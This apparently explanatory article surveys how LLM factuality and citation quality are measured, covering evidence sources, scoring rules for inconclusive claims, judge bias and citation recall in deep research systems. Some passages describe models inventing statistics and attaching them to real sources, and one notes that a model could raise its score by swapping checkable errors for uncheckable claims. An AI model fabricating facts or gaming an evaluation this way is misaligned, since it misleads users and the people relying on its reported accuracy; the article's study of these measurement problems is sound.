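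*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, measured how much the choice of evidence affects a score. The study compared a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by five methods meant to improve factual accuracy. It checked the claims in biographies the models wrote twice with the same verifying model, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article.

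Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that answered at length when Wikipedia passages replaced web results as the evidence. This is a large drop, since the base model had scored only 35% with web evidence. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported, while the web results supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

The evidence source also changed the ranking. Two of the trained versions, FLAME and FactGRPO, scored slightly below the base model when their answers were checked against web evidence, but above it when the same answers were checked against Wikipedia. FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a developer could report a significant improvement or none, depending on the source used.

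However, the test changed more than the source. It used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and a keyword search that selected 25-word passages, so the verifier could miss a fact that was in the article. Human annotators confirmed only 76% of the "supported" verdicts based on Wikipedia and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. These errors may explain part of the new ranking.

The same audit of 300 claims also covered the verdicts based on web search. The annotators, two of the study's authors, had up to ten search results for each claim and could not use their own knowledge or search further. They agreed on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

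These error rates would make a model look much worse than the evidence warrants. Suppose the checker accepts 40 of 100 claims. At the audit's rates, the search results support about 39 of those and 21 of the 60 it rejected, so the score should be about 60%, not 40%. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the rates come only from claims on which the annotators agreed, and the sample was balanced by verdict and relevance rather than random.

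The audit tested only the judgement step. If a claim was true but the search had returned nothing useful, the annotators were supposed to mark that they could not tell. The study counted that answer as unsupported, so the checker got credit for rejecting the claim. The 65% figure therefore does not mean that 65% of the rejected claims were false.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

Better searching cannot find evidence that nobody has written. Glockner and colleagues argue that this is normal for misinformation. One of their examples is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before the claim appeared, no reliable source had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by examining its reasoning, which relied on the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested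 from sharks.

Other false claims are easy to contradict. Any page that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language television network contradicts the claim that it is an English-language one. Glockner and colleagues use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that rules out a claim no matter where the claim came from. They looked at how the fact-checking websites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 claims, and set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam websites.

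| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| With evidence that rules the claim out wherever it came from | 20 |
| With evidence about the source or reasoning behind the claim | 35 |
| By showing that it came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| By noting that no trusted evidence supported it | 5 |
| With expert statements alone | 1 |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from, which an ordinary search on its wording cannot establish. One false story described protests in the Netherlands as opposing COVID-19 measures, when they were about gas extraction. A report on the gas protests refutes the story only if the checker already knows that both accounts describe the same event.

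Once fact-checkers publish an article about a false claim, the counter-evidence that was missing is online. Glockner and colleagues found signs of such articles in the search results for 69.7% of MultiFC's 16,244 false claims. A search-based checker can therefore do well on claims that have already been fact-checked and still fail on new ones.

### Does the argument apply to chatbots?

Glockner and colleagues warn that their findings do not generalize even to other types of misinformation, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. Chatbot claims differ further, because many get details wrong about well-documented subjects and ordinary records contradict them. In *Factcheck-Bench*, ChatGPT named William O. Douglas as the oldest justice on the US Supreme Court in 1980. In the same answer, it said that he had retired in 1975, which any biography would confirm.

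The counts in *Factcheck-Bench* also suggest that missing counter-evidence is less common for chatbots' false claims. Wang and colleagues report 159 false claims and 30 that they could not settle even by hand. If all 30 were false, they would make up about a sixth of the false claims. Another table in the paper implies fewer false claims, which would raise their share to about a fifth. In Glockner and colleagues' sample, fact-checkers had no global counter-evidence for 55 of 75 false claims, or 73%. The two samples are hard to compare because the chatbot answers came from 2023 and many of the questions had known answers.

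Automatic search had more trouble with false claims than with true ones. Of the 222 claims that needed a manual search, 34% were false, compared with at most 19% of the 439 that annotators settled from the automatic results. Counter-evidence existed for most of the false claims that needed a manual search, but the checker's own search would not have found it.

The argument is more convincing for invented details about obscure subjects. If a chatbot makes up a prize for a little-known sculptor, nobody is likely to have written a page saying that she never won it. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found only 9 contradicted claims but 135 inconclusive ones. Their figures are not enough to confirm this, because many of the inconclusive claims may be true.

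A citation makes a claim easier to check because it identifies the source to compare with the claim. Fan and colleagues' judge can reject a claim when the cited paper does not support it, without finding a page that contradicts it. The rejected claim may still be true. For an uncited claim about an obscure subject, the checker may find neither a source to compare nor a contradiction, so the effect on the score depends on how the metric treats claims without evidence.

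## How inconclusive claims are scored

When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, an evaluator can drop the claim, count it as an error or give it partial credit. The choice matters most when many claims are inconclusive. Annotators in Song and colleagues' VeriScore study marked 176 of the 320 claims as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive.

### Why the annotators could not decide

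Three annotators labeled the same 50 claims, and each labeled another 90 alone. All three agreed on 41 of the shared claims, including 15 they judged inconclusive.

Some of these 15 claims were too general to check, such as "Martha had passed away". For the others, the search results left out part of the claim or did not connect its parts, as with the earlier claim about stuffed tigers. Conflicting results did not account for any of the 15.

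Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label for all later experiments, because few claims were contradicted. They had also tried asking models for three labels. They report in the main text that this worked worse, but in an appendix they describe GPT-4o with three labels as the most balanced option. They trained their own checker on GPT-4o's labels, reduced to two categories.

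Like FActScore's "Not supported", the merged label "unsupported" covers both missing and contradicting evidence. Of the 144 claims given this label, 135 (94%) had previously been labeled inconclusive. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

### Three scores for the same text

The 320 labels give very different scores under three simple rules.

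| Treatment of the 135 inconclusive claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 176 / (176 + 9) | 95.1% |
| Count them as errors | 176 / 320 | 55.0% |
| Give half credit | (176 + 67.5) / 320 | 76.1% |

The rule alone moves the result by 40 points, although the text and the labels stay the same.

Each rule amounts to a guess about how many of the inconclusive claims are true. If each one earns a credit *w* between 0 and 1, the score is

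(supported + *w* × inconclusive) / (supported + contradicted + inconclusive)

Counting inconclusive claims as errors sets *w*, the credit each one receives, to 0, and giving them half credit sets it to 0.5. Dropping them gives the same score as setting *w* to 0.951, the precision on checked claims, so it treats inconclusive claims as if they were true as often as checked ones.

The rule can also change which system scores higher. In the invented example from the first section, system A had 38 supported, 2 contradicted and 30 inconclusive claims, and system B had 72, 8 and 10. A leads by 95% to 90% if the evaluator drops the inconclusive claims. B leads by 80% to 54% if they count as errors, and by 86% to 76% if they get half credit. If the evaluator keeps the inconclusive claims in the total, A leads only when each one counts for more than 0.81 of a point.

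### FactBench's half penalty

The evaluator in *FactBench* labels each statement, or unit, as supported, unsupported or undecidable. It uses "undecidable" whenever it lacks confident evidence either way, so "unsupported" has a narrower meaning here than in VeriScore. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combine the labels into a hallucination score:

H = (unsupported + α × undecidable) / √(verifiable units)

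The weight α sets how much an undecidable unit counts compared with an unsupported one, and the team set it to 0.5. Suppose a response has 16 verifiable units, of which 2 are unsupported and 6 are undecidable. The square root of 16 is 4, and the score varies with α as follows:

| α | Calculation | H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2 + 0) / 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | (2 + 3) / 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (2 + 6) / 4 | 2.0 |

H can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage. At α = 0.5, a response four times as long with the same proportions would score 2.5 instead of 1.25. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose the square root so that many correct statements could not hide the errors in a long response.

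The paper bases its α of 0.5 on a manual check of 570 undecidable units from four models. Two annotators found 57% of the units factual and 43% not. The paper reports no third category, so any units the annotators could not settle must be in one of these two groups. If α is meant to match the share of undecidable units that are wrong, 0.5 is close to the average but fits some models better than others. The annotators found 68% of GPT-4o's undecidable units factual, which would imply an α of about 0.32, and 51% of Llama 3.1 405B's, which would imply 0.49. Using 0.5 for both is therefore harsher on GPT-4o.

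The team used H to select prompts but compared models mainly by the share of all units that were supported. That measure gives undecidable units no credit, so it penalizes them twice as heavily as H does.

The way undecidable units were scored affected the comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. On the hardest prompts, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 68.6% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.1%. The larger model had a lower share of unsupported units but the highest share of undecidable ones among the four models. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the 30 cases with the widest gaps and found that the larger model used more subjective words, such as "solid" and "well-known". For example, its answer called a guidebook to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for learning the basics, which the evaluator marked undecidable. The smaller model's answer called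 the same book a guide to the basics, which the evaluator marked supported.

A separate program classified 9.4% of the larger model's units as subjective, compared with 7.5% of the smaller model's. That difference is about as large as the gap in precision, so the explanation is plausible, although the team picked the 30 cases for their large gaps. If the explanation is right, the larger model lost points for opinions that a stricter extractor would have removed.

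Factcheck-GPT, another evaluator in the comparison, relies on a model's own memory when it finds no evidence. This avoids many inconclusive labels, but the model's memory may be wrong or out of date. Factcheck-GPT scored the larger model about a point higher than the smaller one on the hardest prompts.

### When few claims are inconclusive

The scoring rule matters much less when the questions have known answers. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested groups of AI agents on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. Of 85,022 claims in the agents' answers, 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and only 2,189 (2.6%) were unverifiable. Dropping the unverifiable claims gives a score of 93.3%, and counting them as errors gives 90.9%.

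The agents produced 24 outputs per question, so many of these claims probably repeat the same facts.

Jamshidi defines a hallucinated claim as one that is both unsupported and incorrect, and divides the number of such claims by the total number of claims. An unverifiable claim therefore counts the same as a correct one. This has little effect on the rate when 2.6% of the claims are unverifiable, but the same formula would give the 320 VeriScore claims an error rate of only 2.8%.

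### Should inconclusive claims count?

The argument for dropping inconclusive claims is that a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) excludes opinions, such as one memo's statement that the investment view of Home Depot is "constructive", from its error rate. But it gives a separate label, "unverified", to the claim that Home Depot's average sale was $89.11, since the source documents had no matching figure. That claim could be wrong. If an evaluator drops claims like this too, a model can raise its score by replacing checkable errors with claims that nobody can check.

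Counting inconclusive claims as errors prevents a system from improving its score by hiding its evidence. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) does this in its main measure, which divides the number of fully supported claims by the number of all claims evaluated, including those with missing or inaccessible evidence.

Penalizing these claims also makes sense when the purpose is to test citations. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, marks a claim as "Not Supported" if the cited document contains no basis for it. A reader who follows that citation will not find support for the claim, even if it is true. However, the rule is too harsh as a measure of truth, because it treats a true claim about a poorly documented subject the same as an invented one and penalizes a model when the checker's search fails. In the *FactBench* check, more than half of the undecidable units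 were factual, and this rule would have counted them as errors.

As a compromise, *Nomad* (2026) gives partial credit, with 0.5 for a partly supported claim and 0.25 for a claim whose cited sources the evaluator cannot retrieve. The paper's reason is that unavailable content is not the same as a contradiction. That justifies a score above zero, but not 0.25 in particular. If each inconclusive claim earned 0.25, the 320 VeriScore claims would score 65.5%, more than ten points below the half-credit result.

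An evaluator can also report inconclusive claims separately. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* publishes its main measure alongside the share of claims it could assess and the share of those that were fully supported. The main measure is the product of these two shares. For the VeriScore labels, the annotators settled 57.8% of the claims and found 95.1% of those supported, which gives the 55.0% in the table above. A system whose claims were all settled and nearly half contradicted could also score 55.0%.

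Separate figures may not produce a ranking of systems. If system A has better precision and system B has more settled claims, readers choosing between them must still decide how much the inconclusive claims matter. The inconclusive share also depends on the checker, since a cautious one can avoid mistakes by leaving difficult claims open. Separate counts are still the most useful option, because readers can apply any of these scoring rules to them but cannot recover the counts from a single score.

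### When missing evidence counts as a hallucination

Separate labels help only if the checker applies them correctly. *LLMpedia* (2026), which evaluates encyclopedia articles written by language models, instructs its checker to mark a claim "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention it, and "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts it. The prompt includes three worked examples. According to the paper, a checker without this rule fails to separate the two cases and counts too many claims as false.

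*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator judged whether the 900 answers were factually correct. Language models acting as automatic judges then labeled the same answers by comparing them with short reference answers from the datasets.

Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra". A model replies that the capital is Canberra and that parliament moved there in 1927. The added detail is true, but the reference does not contain it. A judge that looks for full support in the reference will call the answer a hallucination, while a judge of factual correctness should accept it.

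The team gave each judge a prompt for each standard. In the prompt for factual correctness, the team told the judge to distinguish missing information from a contradiction. The human annotator found hallucinations in 45% of the answers.

| Judge | Answers labeled hallucinated, support prompt | Answers labeled hallucinated, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71% | 44% |
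| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49% | 44% |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers and missed only 4 hallucinations. Nearly all of these errors go in one direction, so checking more answers would not fix the problem. With the correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 76 and missed 47. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so a judge's overall rate can be nearly correct even when many of its individual labels are wrong. GPT-5-mini's rate of 44% is close to the human rate, but its labels differed from the annotator's on 124 of the 900 answers.

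Valjakka and colleagues also tested whether the added details caused correct answers to be wrongly flagged. When they removed these details from answers judged with the support prompt, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True added details therefore seem to explain much of the error, but not all of it.

The correctness prompt can also make a weak judge too lenient. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the roughly 153 hallucinations in Mistral 7B's answers.

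The reference answers were short, so they left out most of what a model might correctly add. The effect is probably smaller when a checker has several web pages to read. The results depend mainly on one annotator's labels, although a second annotator who independently labeled 300 of the answers largely agreed.

### Bias in automatic judges

Automatic judges can also misread evidence when they have the right document. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on claims from 11 datasets of summaries, answers to questions and similar texts. People had already labeled each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges overestimated the error rate on some datasets and underestimated it on others.

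Two judges with the same overall accuracy can err in opposite directions. On summaries from the TofuEval-MediaSum dataset, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller judge, MiniCheck-RoBERTa, had the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia instead counted summaries with at least one unsupported claim, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

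Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can produce different estimates of how many claims are unsupported. On the ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 Turbo correctly labeled 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse. Suppose the figures were exactly reversed and 20 of 100 claims were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo would reject about 11 of those 20 and 26 of the 80 supported claims, giving an estimated error rate of 36%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would reject about 14 and 38, giving an estimate of 51%. Both estimates are far above the true rate of 20%.

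The judges also often accepted unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document, and often rejected supported claims that paraphrased it. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. A model that writes in its own words may therefore score worse than an equally accurate model that copies. Judges that read a long document in pieces also had trouble with claims that combined facts from different parts, because no single piece supported the whole claim.

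These errors affect comparisons between systems. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, either by reporting a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or by missing one that they did. No judge reversed a significant difference. The five judges date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but the choice of judge still matters. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that regrading short answers with a different model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA.

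A small set of human labels can reduce the bias. Godbole and Jia used labels from one system to adjust the confidence threshold at which Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted a claim, then tested the new threshold on other systems. On one question-answering set, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 14.4 to 3.4 points. They also tried keeping the judge's original labels and correcting the final rate for its known errors. This improved the estimate on one of four sets and worsened it on the other three, partly because the judge's error rates differed between systems.

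## Missing citations and invented facts

Many statements in chatbots' answers have no citation. The model may have just read such a statement on a web page or made it up, and the two standard measures of citation quality do not distinguish between these cases.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines citation recall and citation precision for search engines that write answers with citations in the text. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

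For recall, each sentence is one statement and only the citations inside it count, so an uncited sentence fails. Liu and colleagues expect a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. They exempt a few things, such as questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

Precision needs a rule for pages that support only part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each half. Both citations count as correct because the two pages together support the whole sentence. But if one page supports the whole sentence by itself, citing a second page that supports only half of it counts as an error.

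In early 2023, Liu and colleagues collected answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (citation recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The team left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not cite sources in the text at the time. Both would have had very low citation recall even if their answers were accurate.

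### Five ways to fail

Suppose a model with web search answers a question about a footbridge. Each statement in this invented example has a different problem.

| Problem | Example | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, source read but not cited | The model reads the opening date on the council's website and gives no link | Fails | Not counted |
| True, from training, no source | The model names the right river without searching | Fails | Not counted |
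| Real source that does not support the statement | The model gives the length and links to a page that never mentions it | Fails | Fails |
| Invented source | The model gives the cost and cites a report that does not exist | Fails | Fails |
| False and uncited | The model names the wrong architect | Fails | Not counted |

Citation recall treats all five statements alike, while citation precision distinguishes a bad citation from a missing one. Neither measure distinguishes the correct statement about the river from the incorrect one about the architect, or shows whether the stated length and cost are right.

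The opening date, the river and the architect's name are all examples of under-citation, which means giving no source for a statement that needs one. Fabrication means inventing a fact or a source. The non-existent report is a fabrication, and so is the architect's name if the model made it up instead of copying someone else's mistake. Either problem can lower citation recall, but they need different fixes. The opening date needs a link, and the architect's name needs correcting.

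An evaluator needs more information to tell the five apart. The evaluator can use a log of the pages the model opened to see that it could have read the opening date, but has to check the facts separately to learn that the river is right and the architect is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose an answer contains ten statements. Six have one citation each, and five of those citations support their statement. Citation precision is 5/6, or 83%, and citation recall is 5/10, or 50%. If the five supported statements are true, any number of the other five, from none to all, could also be true.

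| Number of statements (invented) | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by their citation, true | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Citation does not support them, true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citation does not support them, false | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncited, true | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Uncited, false | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| **Share of statements that are true** | **100%** | **80%** | **50%** |

All three answers have the same precision and recall. Here, citation recall is the lowest share of statements that could be true, and it equals the actual share only for answer C.

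### Medical answers

Newer studies still find many unsupported statements. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Wu, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 medical questions, covering 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. They found that between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and that the sources sometimes contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

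Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI described the method in an account of an earlier version of the study. A program called SourceCheckup splits each answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the model provided. A statement therefore doesn't need its own citation, so the test is more lenient than the one Liu and colleagues used. The 30% may still include correct medical facts that the cited pages left out.

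A source that supports a claim may still be a poor basis for a medical decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. An outdated study, or one on a different group of patients, could pass the first two tests and fail the third, which citation recall and precision do not measure.

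### Pages that models find but do not cite

Amani, Lee and colleagues could investigate missing citations in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026) because they had records of the pages each search returned. For the study, 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated 171,264 conversations. The team also sent 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts to newer models from the four companies.

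The team split answers into claims and looked for support in stages. A judge model first read the pages cited right after the claim, then the other pages cited in the answer, and finally pages the search returned but the answer did not cite. If a claim still had no support, the team attributed it to the answering model's own knowledge.

The citations right after a claim supported it 30% to 46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims had support only in pages the answer never cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any of the pages. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 28 pages per answer, and it cited about four of them. Grok's searches returned an average of 41, and its answers averaged fewer than one citation.

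A judge model with web search then rated the claims' factual accuracy from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores for the donated conversations.

| Where the claim found support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page cited right after the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another page cited in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Page found but not cited | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
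| No page | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

On every platform, claims with no support scored lowest. Claims supported only by an uncited page scored almost as well as those with a citation right beside them. For ChatGPT, they scored 0.14 points below the cited claims and 0.49 points above the unsupported ones. A missing citation was therefore a much weaker sign of error when the model had found a page that supported the claim.

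The pattern was less clear when the team sent prompts to the newer models. GPT-5.3's claims averaged 3.47 for accuracy when they had a supporting citation beside them, 2.88 when only an uncited page supported them, and 2.60 when they had no support. In that test, the claims supported only by uncited pages were closer in accuracy to the unsupported claims than to the cited ones.

The sorting is also uncertain. A page that agrees with a claim may not be its source, since the model could have produced the claim from its training. Three people checked the support labels on 30 examples, and their majority view matched the judge's 93% of the time. But they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

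The accuracy scores may understate how accurate unsupported claims are, because the judge also relied on web search. A claim that matched no pages in the first search may be hard to confirm in a second one, even if it is true. The study does not report a human check of these claim-level scores. The team also used different judge models for different platforms, to avoid sending private conversations to other companies, so differences between platforms may partly reflect the judges.

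Invented sources were rare by comparison. The team classed a link as hallucinated if it led to a missing page with no archived copy. About 1.9% of ChatGPT's links met this definition, and the rates for the other three platforms were lower. Nearly all of ChatGPT's suspect links had come from its search results, so some were probably real pages that had since disappeared.

### Tracing the cause of an unsupported sentence

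In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used similar records to find out why sentences fail citation recall. They studied "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, pass notes to one another and write a long report with citations. A fact or its citation can get lost at any of these handovers.

For each failing sentence, a judge model looks at what the agent had in front of it when it wrote the sentence.

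1. It searches the agent's input for passages that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. If there are some, but they leave out a source the sentence needs, the error is insufficient citations.

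If the agent made none of these errors, the judge traces the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeats the test on that agent.

This distinguishes facts the agent read in its input from facts the input doesn't support, whether or not they are true. A correct fact from the model's training therefore counts as a hallucination if nothing in the input supports it.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research questions. The last column below is a rough estimate, equal to the share of sentences that failed multiplied by the share of errors that were hallucinations.

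| System | Citation recall | Hallucinations as a share of errors | Estimated share of sentences hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

AI-Q has twice the citation recall of MS-Agent, yet by this estimate more of its sentences are hallucinations. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both have low citation recall, but for very different reasons that the score alone does not distinguish. Most of MS-Agent's errors concerned citations, and its reports sometimes cited an agent's internal notes instead of the original web page. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it.

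The gap between 13% and 8% is too small to rank AI-Q and MS-Agent with confidence. The sample is small, and one sentence can contribute several errors. When people classified 50 of AI-Q's sentences, their final labels matched the automatic method's 76% of the time.

The team also told AI-Q's main agent not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, with standard errors of three to four points. The system could have achieved this by adding citations or by leaving out uncited facts, and readers can't tell which from the score.

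### Which statements count as uncited?

A citation at the end of a paragraph might cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. Evaluators need a rule for deciding which, and the rule they choose can change the score a great deal.

Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation, at the end of the fourth. The first sentence states common knowledge, that footbridges come in many designs. The cited page supports the second and fourth sentences but does not mention the claims in the first and third.

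| Rule (invented example) | Sentences counted | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation covers only its own sentence, and uncited sentences fail | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| A citation also covers the uncited sentences before it | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| The same, but leave out sentences that need no citation | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Check only sentences that contain a citation | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues use the strict rule in the first row. Hirsch and colleagues come closest to the rule in the third. They use a language model to discard sentences that need no citation and to match citations to the remaining sentences by meaning. They also leave out tables, so wrong figures in a table would not affect a report's score. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard judge skips uncited statements, as in the last row, although the models in that test had instructions to cite their claims.

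Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply the second rule to deep research reports. A program splits the report into sentences and applies each end-of-passage citation to all the uncited sentences before it. This matches how many people cite, but it can count a missing citation as a bad one. The third sentence in the example might be true and come from the model's training data. The strict rule would treat it as uncited, but the second rule attaches a citation to a page that does not support it.

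For each pair of sentence and source, Onweller and colleagues then check whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the facts. The factual test gives one point if the page supports the facts or is consistent with them, and zero if the page contradicts them, if it doesn't mention them, or if the judge is uncertain. Like VeriScore's "unsupported" label, a zero can mean either a contradiction or missing evidence.

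This scoring also penalizes sentences that combine sources. The evaluator tests each source separately, so both citations in the cycling example would probably fail, whereas Liu and colleagues would count them both as correct.

The study tested 14 models. Twelve gave working links more than 94% of the time, but scores on the factual test ranged from 24.4% for OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, but the score doesn't show whether the other 52.3% of its pairs were mostly contradictions or mostly missing details.

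The score also leaves out reports without usable citations. Pixtral Large scored 51.4% on the factual test, slightly above GPT-5.4. But it produced valid citations for only 16.7% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 did so for all of them.

More searching seemed to make the citations worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the factual test fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. That is plausible, but the wide range of sources could equally have led the models to attach true statements to the wrong pages. The factual test does not separate contradicted facts from absent ones, so we cannot tell from its scores how much of the decline came from false statements.

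### Dividing by cited claims or by all claims

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores based on the number of claims that are supported by the pages they cite. "Citation faithfulness" divides this number by the number of claims that have a citation, and "claim groundedness" divides it by the total number of claims. The table gives results for four deep research systems on two of the study's question sets.

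| System | General questions: cited claims | General questions: all claims | AI research questions: cited claims | AI research questions: all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.6% | 28.8% | 80.3% | 41.4% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 71.7% | 56.4% | 75.3% | 64.8% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 72.5% | 39.7% | 82.6% | 51.8% |
| DR Tulu | 64.7% | 46.3% | 79.0% | 62.1% |

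On the AI research questions, Perplexity's system ranks last when the score covers only cited claims and first when it covers all claims. OpenAI's system falls from second place to last. OpenAI's reports cited sources for a smaller share of their claims, so much more of their content counts as unsupported when the score covers all claims.

On the general questions, the average OpenAI report contained 73 claims. Of these, 20 had a citation that supported them, 9 had a citation that did not, and 44 had no citation. As in the worked example, these counts give only a minimum for the share of claims that are true. If the 20 supported claims are true, that share could be anywhere from about 28% to 100%.

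Chen and colleagues describe groundedness as the share of claims that external evidence can verify. But the judge receives only the pages a claim cites, so an uncited claim cannot count as grounded, even if it would be easy to confirm. The judge labels claims as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced, but both scores combine the last two labels. To save money, the team had a small model summarize each page before the judge received it, which may have removed some supporting details.

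The study also shows how lost citations can look like a loss of accuracy. When the team asked the systems to reflect on their reports and revise them, 68% of the revised reports from Perplexity's system had no citations. On the general questions, its citation faithfulness fell from 71.7% to 16.1%. A separate score for how well the reports covered the expected content fell only from 70.9% to 65.7%, so the revisions seem to have kept most of the content but dropped most of the citations.

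### Citing while writing or afterwards

One way to reduce missing citations is to write the answer first and look for sources afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this with citing while writing. The researchers tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, nearly all with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results they highlight.

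| Dataset | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact-checking claims) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

"Coverage" here means the share of the dataset's reference citations that appear in the answer. It does not measure the share of statements with a citation or the share of claims that get a verdict. A method could cite a source for every statement and still have low coverage if the dataset does not list those sources.

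The FEVER results suggest a choice between a few reliable citations and many less reliable ones. Saxena and colleagues describe this trade-off as consistent, but the other datasets do not show it clearly. Citing afterwards doubled both scores on ALCE, while the two approaches were almost equal on REASONS.

The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. Correctness is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the paper defines recall in nearly the same way as coverage. If recall were 27%, like coverage, correctness could not exceed 43%, even with perfect precision. The team may have calculated correctness and coverage over different sets of claims, so the 94% correctness score calls for some caution.

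Human reviewers preferred answers with citations added after writing. They judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of these answers, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. They also found "citation hallucinations" in 37% of the answers cited after writing and 41% of those cited during writing. That label covers both invented sources and real ones outside the dataset's reference collection, so these percentages do not show how often the models made up a source.

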